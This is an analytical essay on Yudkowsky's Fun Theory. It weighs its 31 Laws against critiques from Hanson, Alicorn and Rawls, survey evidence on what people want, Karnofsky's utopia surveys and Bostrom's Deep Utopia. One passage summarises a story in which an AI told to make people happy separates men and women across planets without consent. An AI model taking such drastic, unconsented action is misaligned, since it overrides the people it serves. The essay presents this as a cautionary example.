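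In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Yudkowsky invited readers to invent societies that were strange but arguably better than ordinary utopias. One reader proposed a world in which CEV calls for permanent pleasure and everyone willingly comes to agree. Most of Yudkowsky's conditions would exclude that world, so either the conditions would have to be revised or the world rejected.

Fun Theory's central dilemma is whether its conditions, such as novelty and challenge, should bind people who reject them after reflection. If people would endorse the conditions after reflection, they would have arrived at them anyway, so the conditions add nothing. If people would reject the conditions but remain bound by them, people today have imposed their idea of a good life on those who understand the matter better. People could still choose how to spend their days, but nobody could correct the conditions, which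 is the worst fault of a blueprint. If the conditions don't bind, everything depends on what people conclude after reflection, and the position is full deferral.

The dilemma assumes that somebody has a finished, trustworthy verdict to compare with the conditions. Nobody has one now, and anyone who had one would need a way to tell whether it was trustworthy.

### A forecast of reflection

The conditions could be forecasts of what people will conclude after reflection. A forecast is useful until the event happens, so the conditions would add something even if people later endorsed every one of them. They would still serve all four of Yudkowsky's purposes, including giving people something to hope for and showing builders what an AI might leave out.

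But a forecast that humanity will reject permanent bliss does not by itself give anyone the right to stop a person who wants it now. Treating the theory as a forecast therefore doesn't escape the dilemma.

The forecast may also be wrong. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up empty. (The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.) No hunter-gatherer could have predicted the computer scientist's wish. But both want to succeed at something difficult, so a forecast about the structure of their lives would have been more accurate than one about their activities. This is a single, convenient comparison, and someone who chose permanent bliss would not fit the pattern.

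Two readers of the series disagreed about how far anyone could predict the result of very long reflection. One expected curious people's values to drift by accident, which would make a detailed forecast impossible. A person might notice a flock of birds, decide to try living as a swarm, and come back with different values. The other compared human values to a formula for pi, which fits on a small piece of paper and determines the ten-thousandth digit, though nobody can read that digit off the paper. On this view, one correct answer exists but may be too hard to work out.

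### A check for errors

A process meant to reveal what people want can get it badly wrong. Yudkowsky imagined one that replaces Fred, the man who wanted a diamond, with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves. If an extrapolation recommends a world with no learning, no difficulty and no choices, then either those things matter less than people think or the extrapolation has failed. The "Last Judge" of the 2004 paper could use the conditions to look for such failures.

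When a check of this kind conflicts with reflection, the builders stop and look for a mistake. If they find none, and can understand why people would give the condition up, they give it up too. Yudkowsky said he could accept handing the world to a volition he couldn't comprehend, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so.

The conditions are useful for this purpose only if they exclude many bad worlds and few good ones. Yudkowsky gave reasons to worry that they exclude too few bad worlds and too many good ones.

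### Worlds with one thing missing

*Value is Fragile* describes three minds that each have nearly all of human value. One lacks boredom, so it replays a single ideal experience forever. Another has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a mind like the third is possible.

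Yudkowsky concluded that losing one of several values can make the whole future worthless, though not every loss would do so. MacAskill examines a similar idea in *Better Futures* (2025), where he treats value as a product of factors. Suppose that ten conditions each have a score from 0 to 1. If nine score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9 but the product is zero. If all ten score 0.9, the average is the same but the product is about 0.35. MacAskill uses "eutopia" to mean a future close to the best achievable, while Yudkowsky uses it to mean a good place that people would want to live in.

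If value works like a product, an incomplete list is dangerous, because a world could score 1 on all ten conditions and still be worthless because it fails an eleventh that nobody wrote down. Passing the check would therefore show much less than failing it. An incomplete list is also dangerous if value is a sum, as in the 2004 paper. Losing one of the 245 terms might matter little by itself, but an AI that ignores a term may drive it as low as it can go.

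Yudkowsky's short story about a failed utopia, posted on 21 January 2009, shows how a list can miss something. A well-meaning programmer tells an AI to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions. The AI must not want to lie, arrange people's lives for them or alter their minds. It decides that men and women can't make each other as happy as other partners could, so it moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates new companions for both. It also makes people young again, heals their injuries and prevents lethal violence.

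Life on Mars meets many of Yudkowsky's conditions. The men have healthy bodies and new sensations. They face a hard and lasting challenge because they must rebuild science and technology themselves. No superior mind overshadows them, since the AI shuts down for good once 90 per cent of humanity wants it dead. But the main character, Stephen Grass, has lost his wife and daughter through a change nobody consulted him about.

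The AI expects people to be considerably happier within about a week, so Yudkowsky's own advice to imagine a typical day for someone who has got used to a new world might miss what is wrong with this one. A judge would also have to ask how people came to be there and what they had lost. Even a judge who knew all the facts might not see a failure. One reader thought the arrangement didn't sound so bad, because the quest to reunite humanity would give people a noble purpose.

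The AI tells Stephen that it knows exactly how humans, on reflection, would have wanted it programmed, but that its programmer never made it care. A 108th precaution, against separating families, would have prevented this disaster but perhaps not the next one. The story therefore supports Yudkowsky's decision to keep lists of conditions out of an AI's goals.

Asking only that people end up satisfied wouldn't help. A reader of the story suggested wishing for a future where he would never regret the wish. Another replied that the AI could grant it by removing his capacity for regret.

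### Good futures that look wrong

A judge might also reject a good world because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky made this point in 2004 with his American of 1800. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) he returned to it with Benjamin Franklin, who might agree that life had improved by the twenty-first century but would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky thought part of the discomfort would come from the improvements themselves. In the sixteenth century people set cats on fire for entertainment, and someone who enjoyed this might find its absence strange.

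He thought shocking ideas could still be bad, since most possible changes make things worse. He called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all bad arguments.

As an experiment, he tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of a plausible improvement that offended him, he added it. For example, the inhabitants consider it rude to discuss science in public, just as people now avoid giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he liked the result better than his serious proposals, which he had designed to look safe and reasonable. He began to think that abolishing textbooks might be a good idea.

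Yudkowsky's first reaction changed quickly, but that doesn't show that his second opinion was better. He found the imagined world so seductive that he had to make an effort to resist it, and he suspected that it is unwise to picture one's ideal future in too much detail. A person who spends months on an imagined society may come to like it through familiarity rather than by learning that it is good.

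*Building Weirdtopia* turns the experiment into a method. Yudkowsky observed that utopias and dystopias both confirm the opinions their authors started with. A *weirdtopia* should unsettle its author but arguably be better than the utopia. In his utopia for science, everyone over nine understands Newton's physics and evolution, and people treat great scientists like rock stars. In his weirdtopia, people keep science secret and admit newcomers through frightening rituals. A person may know only basic science, but will have independently made revolutionary discoveries in it.

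He left economics, sex, government, technology and the mind for readers to try. They found it much easier to surprise people than to agree on what would be better. One reader proposed a president chosen at random who never learns of the appointment. Officials would follow the president around, note anything that sounded like a decree, and carry it out after the term ended if it was constitutional. Another imagined a society that regards wealth as a kind of cheating, because people should be able to live by their wits. A suggestion about sex and punishment struck a different reader as close to hell.

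Structural conditions can help a judge distinguish a change that is strange from one that loses something. Secret science would horrify many scientists, but it would give more people the chance to make a discovery. Its clear drawback is that people couldn't compare notes or easily build on each other's work. A judge could discuss that drawback without treating the scientists' horror as evidence.

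### How much a failed check would show

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate why the choice of conditions matters. It assumes that an extrapolation has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and that the judge raises an alarm if the predicted world breaks some rule. The last column gives the chance that the extrapolation is faulty once the judge has raised the alarm.

| What raises the alarm | Chance of alarm if faulty | Chance of alarm if sound | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
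|---|---|---|---|
| Anything shocking | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Loss of something good futures often drop | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| Loss of something good futures rarely drop | 90% | 5% | 67% |

The bottom figure is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 0.09 / 0.135. The judge learns nothing from shock if Yudkowsky was right in 2004 that even the best future is guaranteed to horrify people today. The judge can learn a lot from a condition that survives most good changes. But calculating the condition's value requires an estimate of how often sound reflection would reject it, so the check depends on how accurate that estimate is.

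Fragility makes a pass less informative. If extrapolations can go wrong in many ways, a particular condition might catch only 20 per cent of the faulty ones. With the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms, a pass would lower the chance of a fault only from 10 per cent to about 8.6 per cent. Several conditions together would catch more, provided they caught different faults, but they would also raise more false alarms.

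This role avoids the dilemma better than a forecast does, because the conditions can now change what people do. The main danger is that builders might keep adjusting the extrapolation until it gives the answers they expect. Each adjustment could look like fixing an error, but together they could turn the conditions into a blueprint. To prevent this, the builders would need to identify faults without referring to the result. For example, they might run the process from slightly different starting points and see whether its conclusions change.

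### A floor during the transition

People might have to live with a powerful AI for years before any deep reflection is complete. Meanwhile, they could treat some conditions as a *provisional floor*, a minimum that binds until people have had a fair chance to reconsider it. This addresses the dilemma because the floor adds something while there is no verdict and gives way once there is one.

A floor is easiest to defend when it protects the ability to reflect. Someone who takes a drug that ends all desire will never reconsider, and a society that took it could not correct its mistake. A temporary ban on imposing such changes would keep the choice open. A rule that everyone must become 2 per cent more capable each year would be much harder to justify, because it would force people in one direction before anyone knew whether it was right.

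Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2004 when he treated the wishes of very distant future selves mainly as warnings. If those selves will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, that may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. But it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

People must be able to revise the floor, and its own rules should not prevent this. Yudkowsky noticed this problem when he considered requiring compromise in all decisions. A society with that requirement would have to compromise on how to end it, and so might never be able to. He also thought that an AI should start from humanity's combined wishes, because people could later choose to give every individual a separate say. If it started with separate individuals, nothing could revise the rules for how they affect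 one another, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time.

The drawback is that some people will have to wait. A person in severe distress might have good reasons to want permanent bliss today. Exceptions might help them, but somebody would have to judge each case. A floor can also influence the verdict, since people who spend their lives on difficult challenges may learn to value difficulty. Removing the floor wouldn't solve this, because people who lived without challenges would also get used to their way of life.

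"Provisional" rules may never end if the people who benefit from them decide when the transition is over. Whether a floor is temporary therefore depends on how a society makes and revises its choices.

### A permanent override

Some people might want certain conditions to stay binding forever, whatever people later conclude on reflection. This would protect people if the process of reflection went wrong without anyone noticing. But it doesn't escape the dilemma, because those who choose it knowingly accept the main fault of a blueprint.

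An override also adds little to a good check, which already lets people stop, look for mistakes and demand an explanation. The override matters only if they have found no mistake and understood the explanation, and the condition still binds them. By then the condition has lost its support, because Yudkowsky's only argument for it was that people would want it on reflection.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains another argument against overrides. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to build a safe superintelligence and honestly afraid of ruining the future. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building one. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen. They would want him to distrust his present opinions, imagine a wiser version of himself, and include everyone else in the process. Yudkowsky decided to follow the advice he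 would give them. Someone who wants a permanent override for novelty or challenge has to explain why builders with other convictions shouldn't have one too.

*Value is Fragile* allows people to revise their values, though it may seem to favour an override because Yudkowsky says there that people can't let go of the steering wheel and still get a valuable future. He also says that people abandon an old rule on the authority of some higher one. On this view, they could give up even boredom, provided their other values gave them a reason and they didn't lose it through a programming error. He strongly expected them to keep it, because he had ranked it among the most important human qualities in *In Praise of Boredom*.

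The best candidate for a permanent rule is that people must always be able to revise their other rules. It governs how a society decides, and leaves open how interesting anyone's life should be. Even this rule has a drawback, because it would forbid some irrevocable promises.

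## The thirty-one laws: general structure or one author's taste?

Yudkowsky summed up the series on 26 January 2009 in *31 Laws of Fun*, which gives the advice without the theory. He addressed it to "the would-be author or futurist" who wants to imagine a world where people might want to live. He didn't show that one world could obey all the laws at once, leaving that as an exercise for the reader, "at least for now". He also borrowed the wording of the Ninth Amendment to the US Constitution to say that his list did not rule out other laws, and gave humour as an example of something he had left out.

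A commenter suggested that anyone describing a good world should list what to exclude rather than what to include, because people presumably object to fewer things than they like or don't mind. Another called this a false choice, since a rule can also allow something only under certain conditions. Yudkowsky's list contains such rules, including one that would let people have dangerous tools once they are capable enough to build them.

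### Sorting the list

The table applies the swap test to all 31 laws. A law counts as structural if people could swap their activities for quite different ones and still obey it.

| Kind of law | Count | Laws, numbered in the order of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Structural constraint | 16 | 3 challenge in place of drudgery; 4 novelty; 5 growing intelligence, at a pace people can absorb; 8 steady improvement; 9 pleasant surprises; 10 doing things for oneself; 11 growing stronger; 12 lasting consequences; 13 steering one's own life; 14 no competition with vastly superior minds; 17 no harmful extra options; 18 no constant dangerous temptations; 19 difficult locks in place of total protection; 20 room to discover truths for oneself; 24 less extreme pain; 30 something to care about beyond oneself |
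| Carries content | 5 | 6 full use of body and senses; 15 communities small enough to excel in; 16 a real say in a small group's politics; 21 a need for other people, including real romantic partners; 22 a better match between men and women |
| Limit on altering minds | 1 | 23 change environments first, then prefer small mental changes to large ones |
| Advice for imagining or writing | 9 | 1 picture a typical day; 2 leave out worthy activities that nobody enjoys; 7 ask what would be exciting; 25 don't be afraid of noise; 26 treat repulsive characters as a sign of a deeper flaw; 27 include things that would shock you; 28 don't just confirm your own ideals; 29 treat lasting gloom as a sign of a missed problem; 31 give characters something to care about short of catastrophe |

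Sixteen of the thirty-one laws are structural. Ten of these exclude a society in which everyone has taken a drug for permanent contentment. The other six do not, because people who lie still and want nothing are not in pain, tempted by dangerous offers or overshadowed by stronger minds. These six exclude other things, such as a game that lets players bypass every obstacle.

Some laws could go in a different row. The law about growing intelligence also limits altering minds, since it warns against becoming smarter too fast. The law about superior minds lets builders either keep such minds away from people or change people's emotions so that being unnecessary doesn't bother them. The second option changes people without changing their society.

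Yudkowsky's law about pain starts from his claim that an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a very skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. One remedy for this imbalance would keep pain but make it proportionate, so that touching a hot stove causes a blister but glancing away for two seconds never puts anyone in a wheelchair for life. The other would abolish pain. He doesn't choose between them for the real world and says only that stories can't use the second, so the law is partly advice for writers. So is the law about caring for something beyond oneself, in which he warns that a good world will run short of victims to rescue.

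A strict reader could move these four laws out of the first row and count only 12 structural constraints. A generous reader could keep them and add three more, for a total of 19. The first is the advice to ask what would be exciting, which is effectively a rule against boredom. The second is the law about politics, since people could have a say in their own rules whatever they did all day. The third is the law about body and senses, because Yudkowsky allows people to change their bodies to suit new challenges.

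The law about men and women is harder to defend as a general principle. Yudkowsky says that the range of qualities in men doesn't match the range that women want, or vice versa, and suggests nudging the two until the problem becomes solvable. The law would barely apply in a population where few people want a partner of the opposite sex.

Four of the five content laws concern other people, while the structural laws are mostly about individuals. In a January 2020 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that transhumanists (people who want to use technology to change the human condition) tend to imagine better individuals, who are happier, smarter and longer-lived. Yet most people, when asked what makes their lives meaningful, put their relationships first. Ngo's own list of possible improvements has a section on relationships, which includes astronomically long friendships and an end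 to loneliness.

The imbalance may come from the test as much as from Yudkowsky's taste. A requirement that people need one another excludes hermits, however good their lives are otherwise, so the test will count it as content. If most people care more about their relationships than about novelty, the most structural laws are not necessarily the most important ones.

### Whose boredom?

Hanson commented on *In Praise of Boredom* that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way. He suspected that Yudkowsky had described "the Eliezer concept of boring" rather than the human one. Such people may want a new car every year and a promotion every two years as signs of status, without expecting to learn anything. If he is right, even an obvious taste for new things is poor evidence for Yudkowsky's law that people should have novelty, preferably of a kind that teaches them something.

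A reader replied that such lives probably change more from year to year than they appear to, and that the people living them would find a truly static world unbearable. That may well be true, but it shows only that people need some change, a much weaker requirement than continual learning. The reader also suggested that novelty could be a "far" value, one people hold when thinking about life in the abstract but seldom act on from day to day. In that case, watching how people spend their evenings would not settle whether they value novelty.

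Another commenter divided video game players into those who can enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times and those who must have the latest Final Fantasy, a series of long adventures. The commenter thought giving the first group Final Fantasy 777 would waste energy when they would be happy with Mario Kart 9. Since people who want ever more complex fun will use far more energy, the commenter wondered whether the two groups should divide everything equally. The Final Fantasy group would consume its half exponentially, while the Mario Kart group would play for longer.

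If the observable universe were split equally, the people who want growing complexity would lose very little. If their lives must improve by 2 per cent a year, losing half the universe would shorten them by only about a century. The Mario Kart players, whose minds stay the same size, could live on the other half for vastly longer. So the two groups needn't agree about boredom, as long as something stops the growing minds from taking the other half when their own runs out.

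### Alicorn's objections

In *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012), the LessWrong writer Alicorn went through the laws one by one. She doubted that any list could satisfy everyone, so she didn't propose a better one. She argued that if everyone has to live by the same laws forever, any mistake in them will force some people to choose between unwanted changes to their minds and a world that is subtly or glaringly wrong for them.

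Alicorn's main example was the law about doing things for oneself. A friend had told her that for many people the worst thing in life is knowing that they aren't good at much. She objected to enforcing self-reliance, though she didn't want to stop anyone from becoming self-reliant. She wanted to play the flute now, and might not be interested in whittling one until the seventeenth century of her life. She also didn't want to eat insects for fifty years while she worked out how to fire clay pots.

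She also asked why life should keep getting better, since she would gladly stay forever at a level that was already wonderful. She responded with only a long scream to the law about not knowing what improvements lie ahead.

In his law about the senses, Yudkowsky wrote that a good world might resemble the ancestral savanna more than a windowless office. Alicorn replied that evolution had fitted her ancestors to survive on the savanna, not to flourish there, and that she would prefer a park in a mild climate or a beautifully designed house. A reader pointed out that, under the law, a good world only has to be more like a savanna than an office is. Alicorn wasn't sure she wanted even that, since offices have air conditioning. This exchange supports counting the law among those with real content, because two people who both want to use their senses fully can still disagree about the savanna.

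She saw an outright contradiction between nudging men and women towards each other and the next law, under which people should try changing the environment before they change minds. In three minutes she thought of several environmental changes that might help, including perfect birth control, more privacy and better information about how to be good in bed. "Contradiction" is a little strong, since Yudkowsky allows small mental changes once the alternatives have failed, but he went straight to the nudge without trying environmental changes first.

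### Counting blades of grass

The philosopher John Rawls dealt with a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted people with very different aims to be able to agree on principles of justice, so he couldn't begin with a detailed picture of a good life. His *thin theory of the good* covers only what rational people would want regardless of their other aims, such as liberty, opportunity, income and the social conditions for self-respect. Beyond that, what is good for a person depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful thought, knowing the relevant facts.

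Rawls added the *Aristotelian Principle*, a generalisation about human psychology. It holds that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more developed or more complex. Someone who plays both chess and draughts well will usually prefer chess. This is close to Yudkowsky's laws about challenge and novelty, but Rawls treats it as a tendency people should consider when planning their lives, not as part of the definition of a good life.

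Rawls illustrates the difference with an imaginary man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man really enjoys nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him and that a rational plan for his life would centre on it.

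Yudkowsky would probably say that something is missing from the grass counter's life, as he said of Peer, the carver of table legs. One of Rawls's conditions is that there is no feasible way to change the man, but the advanced technology Yudkowsky has in mind would provide one. Someone would then have to decide whether to use it. The law about novelty counts against leaving him as he is, while the law about altering minds counts against rewriting the one thing he enjoys. Builders could try changing his environment first, but Rawls supposed that no other activity gives him pleasure. The exercise Yudkowsky left to his readers therefore seems to have no solution in this case unless one law takes priority over the other.

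Rawls also has a looser version of the law about small communities. He thinks self-respect normally requires only that a person belong to some group whose members value what that person does. The grass counter would need a group that values his counting, but he wouldn't have to be the best counter in a band of fifty.

### Which life people choose

Psychologists have asked people directly whether they want a life full of new experiences. In *A psychologically rich life* (2022), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate describe such a life as one with varied, interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. They contrast it with a happy life, which is comfortable and pleasant, and a meaningful life, which is devoted to a purpose.

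Oishi and colleagues had already run a survey in 2020 that made people choose between a happy, a meaningful and a psychologically rich life. Guideposts' *What Is Happiness to You?* reports a sample of 3,728 people in nine countries. According to Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life*, between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent of people in each country chose the happy life, and between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent the meaningful one. The psychologically rich life came last, ranging from 6.7 per cent in Singapore to 16.8 per cent in Germany. Quartz puts the figure at 16 per cent in Japan, Korea and India, so the preference is not limited to Western countries.

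These results offer Hanson some support, since at least 83 per cent of people in every country preferred a life other than the rich one. But the options differed in more than novelty, and someone could want to go on learning without wanting any drama. *Individuals' Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, a Swedish study that borrowed its adjectives from Oishi's group, described the rich life as "eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising" and the happy one as pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable.

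People also gave richness more weight when they looked back. In a second study, Oishi and colleagues asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of the Americans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. Among the Koreans, 35 per cent said this, while 27.6 per cent said they would have been happier. One person regretted not taking a four-year degree and missing some interesting experiences. The two sets of percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one question was about a single regretted event and the other was about a whole life.

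*Differing worldviews* reports that openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, is the strongest predictor of leading this kind of life. Since Yudkowsky wrote for readers who enjoy long essays about imaginary futures, their agreement with him is weak evidence about people in general.

Age may matter too. Westgate told Quartz that she suspects young adults accept discomfort in order to explore, while older people turn to familiar activities and close friends. Yudkowsky had wondered in *In Praise of Boredom* whether people tolerate more repetition as they age because they have less time left to use anything they discover. Nobody can yet test whether that is the reason. If it is, people with a thousand years ahead of them might go on exploring, but if the cause is something else, such as having found out what they like, they might spend the extra centuries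 on their favourite things.

Some psychologists doubt that a preference for richness shows anything general about a good life. Kashdan, in *Psychological Richness*, compares a contented monk who has spent decades in a stone room with a restless friend who quits good jobs and falls in and out of love. Drawing on a draft critique by other researchers, he says it is a mistake to go from "some people value richness" to "everyone would benefit from it". When Oishi's group asked people to describe an ideal life in their own words, the respondents mentioned family, work, money, stability and peace. Richness mostly appeared after the researchers gave them a list that included it.

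Another objection in the critique is that, if new perspectives are good in themselves, then starving or living in a war zone should be good for anyone who learns enough from it. Yudkowsky's laws avoid this conclusion because they include a limit on extreme pain as well as novelty. The monk is still a problem for them, because his life lacks novelty, surprise and probably steady improvement.

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* offers some evidence on steady improvement. It reports that 97 per cent of people would ideally be happy rather than unhappy, and that more than 70 per cent set their ideal level of happiness above their present one. The ideal level differs between cultures and tends to be highest in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. These results support making life better than it is now, but they give less support to endless improvement,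 since people who can name an ideal level might, like Alicorn, be content to reach it and stay there.

### Whole worlds and single improvements

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports asking several hundred people to rate descriptions of entire utopias. He used the most appealing descriptions he could find and some of his own, but none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The highest-rated was a world of freedom, in which people may do whatever they like if they don't interfere with others. It did well even though the respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing, and a utopia centred on government did very badly. The freedom description also gave everyone wealth, friends and fulfilment, but a version without these still came third.

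Single improvements were much more popular. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky says that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial or sexual discrimination each scored 4.5 or more. This gives some support to listing conditions rather than drawing up a blueprint, but all three conditions remove a familiar evil, and none resembles a demand for challenge or surprise. The survey therefore fits Orwell's view that people agree more easily about what to escape than about what to do afterwards.

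Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because any particular way of life suits only a few people, and alien because readers miss things they value but can't easily name. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community with a four-hour working day and plenty of time for music, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but when Karnofsky pictures the whole community, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain. An abstract utopia of free choice avoids these problems, but it is hard to picture and so not very inspiring.

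Yudkowsky's list has the same difficulty. "Life should contain novelty" is compatible with almost everyone's tastes but too abstract to picture, while the hunter-gatherers who string their own bows are vivid but put Alicorn off. A commenter on Alicorn's essay noticed that nobody in any published utopia watches videos of kittens, though people in a real one would want to spend hundreds of hours doing so.

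Readers disagree even about the standard dystopia, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where society keeps people content with drugs, sex and entertainment. Karnofsky finds that society dull, homogeneous and alien. Another of Alicorn's commenters wrote "Awesome! Can't wait." about the lives of the upper castes, though the commenter disliked the treatment of the lower ones.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky give opposite advice about strangeness. Yudkowsky wants authors to imagine a better world that would shock them. Alicorn replied that nobody designs a house to shock themselves, and that her own is the right way up with no plumbing on the roof. Karnofsky thinks that many changes sound bad when one imagines everybody making them at once, but turn out well when different people choose differently and move one step at a time. Karnofsky's advice suits people who have to live in the result, while Yudkowsky's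 is more useful for discovering which of one's objections are only habit.

### Making things available

A defender of the laws could say that they govern what a world offers, not what people choose. There should always be something new to learn, but the monk can stay in his room and the bowler can keep bowling. Ngo's catalogue similarly includes growth, adventure and pleasant surprises, but also "tending your garden", because "continuous striving isn't for everyone".

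This reply works well for novelty, challenge and growth, but it fails for laws that keep something out of reach. Six of the sixteen structural laws withhold something, namely knowledge of future improvements, the company of superior minds, extra options, dangerous temptations, easy access to dangerous tools, and truths that people could discover for themselves. Yudkowsky can't answer that people are free to ignore what they don't want, because he argues that an unused shortcut can spoil a challenge just by being there.

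Alicorn noticed that many of the laws have the form "people should not have X". Unless somebody deceives the inhabitants, they will know that somebody chose to leave X out. She compared the difficulties this creates to busywork at school. If an AI could get her out of trouble but won't, or knows an answer but withholds it, the struggle already seems fake to her. She and Yudkowsky agree that knowing about an easy way out can ruin a challenge, but she thinks hiding it doesn't help. People like her would need a world that has the shortcut, even though people who feel as Yudkowsky does would need it gone.

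### Different rules in different places

The obvious solution is to let people live under different laws. Karnofsky imagines a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without evils such as disease and hunger, and another to constant pleasure. The third leads to a world of ambitious art, games and science, where people still compete and suffer disappointments. The fourth is similar but calmer. Anyone may add a door. People also choose how they will get to reconsider. They can remember that a silent password will bring them back, or they can forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years.

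This arrangement has room for the monk, the grass counter and both kinds of game player. It also makes constant pleasure less dangerous, since people who choose it come back and can decide again. But a person who has forgotten the waiting room isn't fully steering their own life, and the door to pleasure is the kind of temptation Yudkowsky wanted to make hard to reach. Karnofsky starts every citizen in the waiting room, so it's unclear what happens to a child born behind one of the doors.

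A reader of Alicorn's essay proposed varying the rules from person to person. Someone who wants only to play the flute would get a flute at the start and earn all their other rewards by playing it. The reader thought the world could adapt its rules to individuals without letting them choose the rules. But then something has to study each person and design rules to suit them, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid when he asked for stable rules that are the same for everyone. Letting people move between places with different fixed rules would preserve more of their agency.

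With local variation, most of the laws would describe life only in particular places. Only a few, such as being able to leave, would have to hold everywhere.

### What reflection could settle

Yudkowsky's own standard is what people would want on reflection, which surveys don't measure. Someone who picks the happy life in a questionnaire has thought about it for about a minute, and might choose differently after a few centuries. The answers about regret are weak evidence that people value interesting experiences more when they look back, though only some people do.

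The monk is the harder case, because he has had decades to think. He may be mistaken, and knowing more might change his mind. But nothing in the evidence suggests that he and the adventurer would come to want the same life if they thought for long enough. If they wouldn't, the law about novelty holds for the adventurer but not for the monk. Builders who didn't know which kind of person they were building for would still have a reason to make novelty plentiful, since the monk can ignore it if the adventurer needs it, but they would have no such reason to hide shortcuts or answers from everyone.

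## Challenge when machines can do everything better

Hiding a few shortcuts would achieve little if machines offered one for every task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a world "solved" in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which supposes that advanced AI goes well, whereas his *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with how it might go wrong. Human labour becomes obsolete, and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". People can also reshape human nature as they please.

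According to Matthew Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom separates two problems. *Shallow redundancy* is the loss of paid work, which Bostrom thinks a good leisure culture could deal with by teaching people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation. *Deep redundancy* begins when machines also take over what people do to improve themselves. A woman without a job could still go running to stay fit or study Italian, but she wouldn't need to if tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept and a machine could edit the language straight into her brain.

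Yudkowsky wanted people to give up low-quality work to make room for better work. Such work is better partly because people learn from it and grow stronger. In a solved world, they can gain that knowledge and strength without working.

Learning may continue to require human effort for a long time. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Johnathan Bi, 2025), Bostrom describes what downloading a skill would require. A machine would have to read the state of billions or trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that add the skill without damaging other knowledge or altering the person's character too much, and make those changes physically. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, so until one exists, people will have to keep learning by reading, thinking and talking.

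In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a machine that is better than any parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving comfort. A runner who refuses muscle-building robots harms nobody else, but parents who refuse better care may be giving their child a worse upbringing. They therefore need a reason for refusing that doesn't depend on their own growth.

### Bostrom's five replies

According to The Independent, Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats them as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

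The first reply is that people could still feel pleasure. Someone could walk through the woods at sunrise and feel the joy of a first child's birth mixed with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity, then feel a different mixture in the afternoon. Machines could add a sense of profound meaning, which some drugs already produce. People would then not need to fear feeling bored or empty. But this preserves little of Fun Theory beyond feeling good because, as in a society kept permanently blissful by a drug, nobody has to learn anything, make an effort or decide what happens next.

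Rich experience requires more of people. They could spend centuries reading great books with the judgement of a great literary critic, or contemplating scientific truths that machines had already discovered. Such a life could engage their minds and senses fully, and it meets the condition of novelty because they would go on learning. But they would only be taking in what others had made or discovered. They could hardly fail, and their reading would make no difference to anything outside themselves.

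Activities done for their own sake don't have to be new. Bostrom suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be no less valuable than a cup drunk a century earlier. That number is one more than the count of table legs Peer carves in *Permutation City*. Yudkowsky saw Peer as a mind with nothing left to do, but Bostrom treats the tea as a pleasure that renews itself, an idea he shares with Fischer. Astral Codex Ten describes a British aristocrat who walks his dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He keeps some agency because he plans his own days, but his life doesn't have to be difficult or get any better.

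*Artificial purpose* restores difficulty by having people take up a goal in order to have something to strive for, as climbers do on Everest. They can fail, learn from failing, and grow stronger by their own efforts. Lasting consequences are harder to achieve, because the climb changes the climber's memories and reputation but not the mountain. Agency depends on who chooses the goal. Hammerton notes that Bostrom would let AI design the tasks, but an AI that designed all of them would be planning people's lives.

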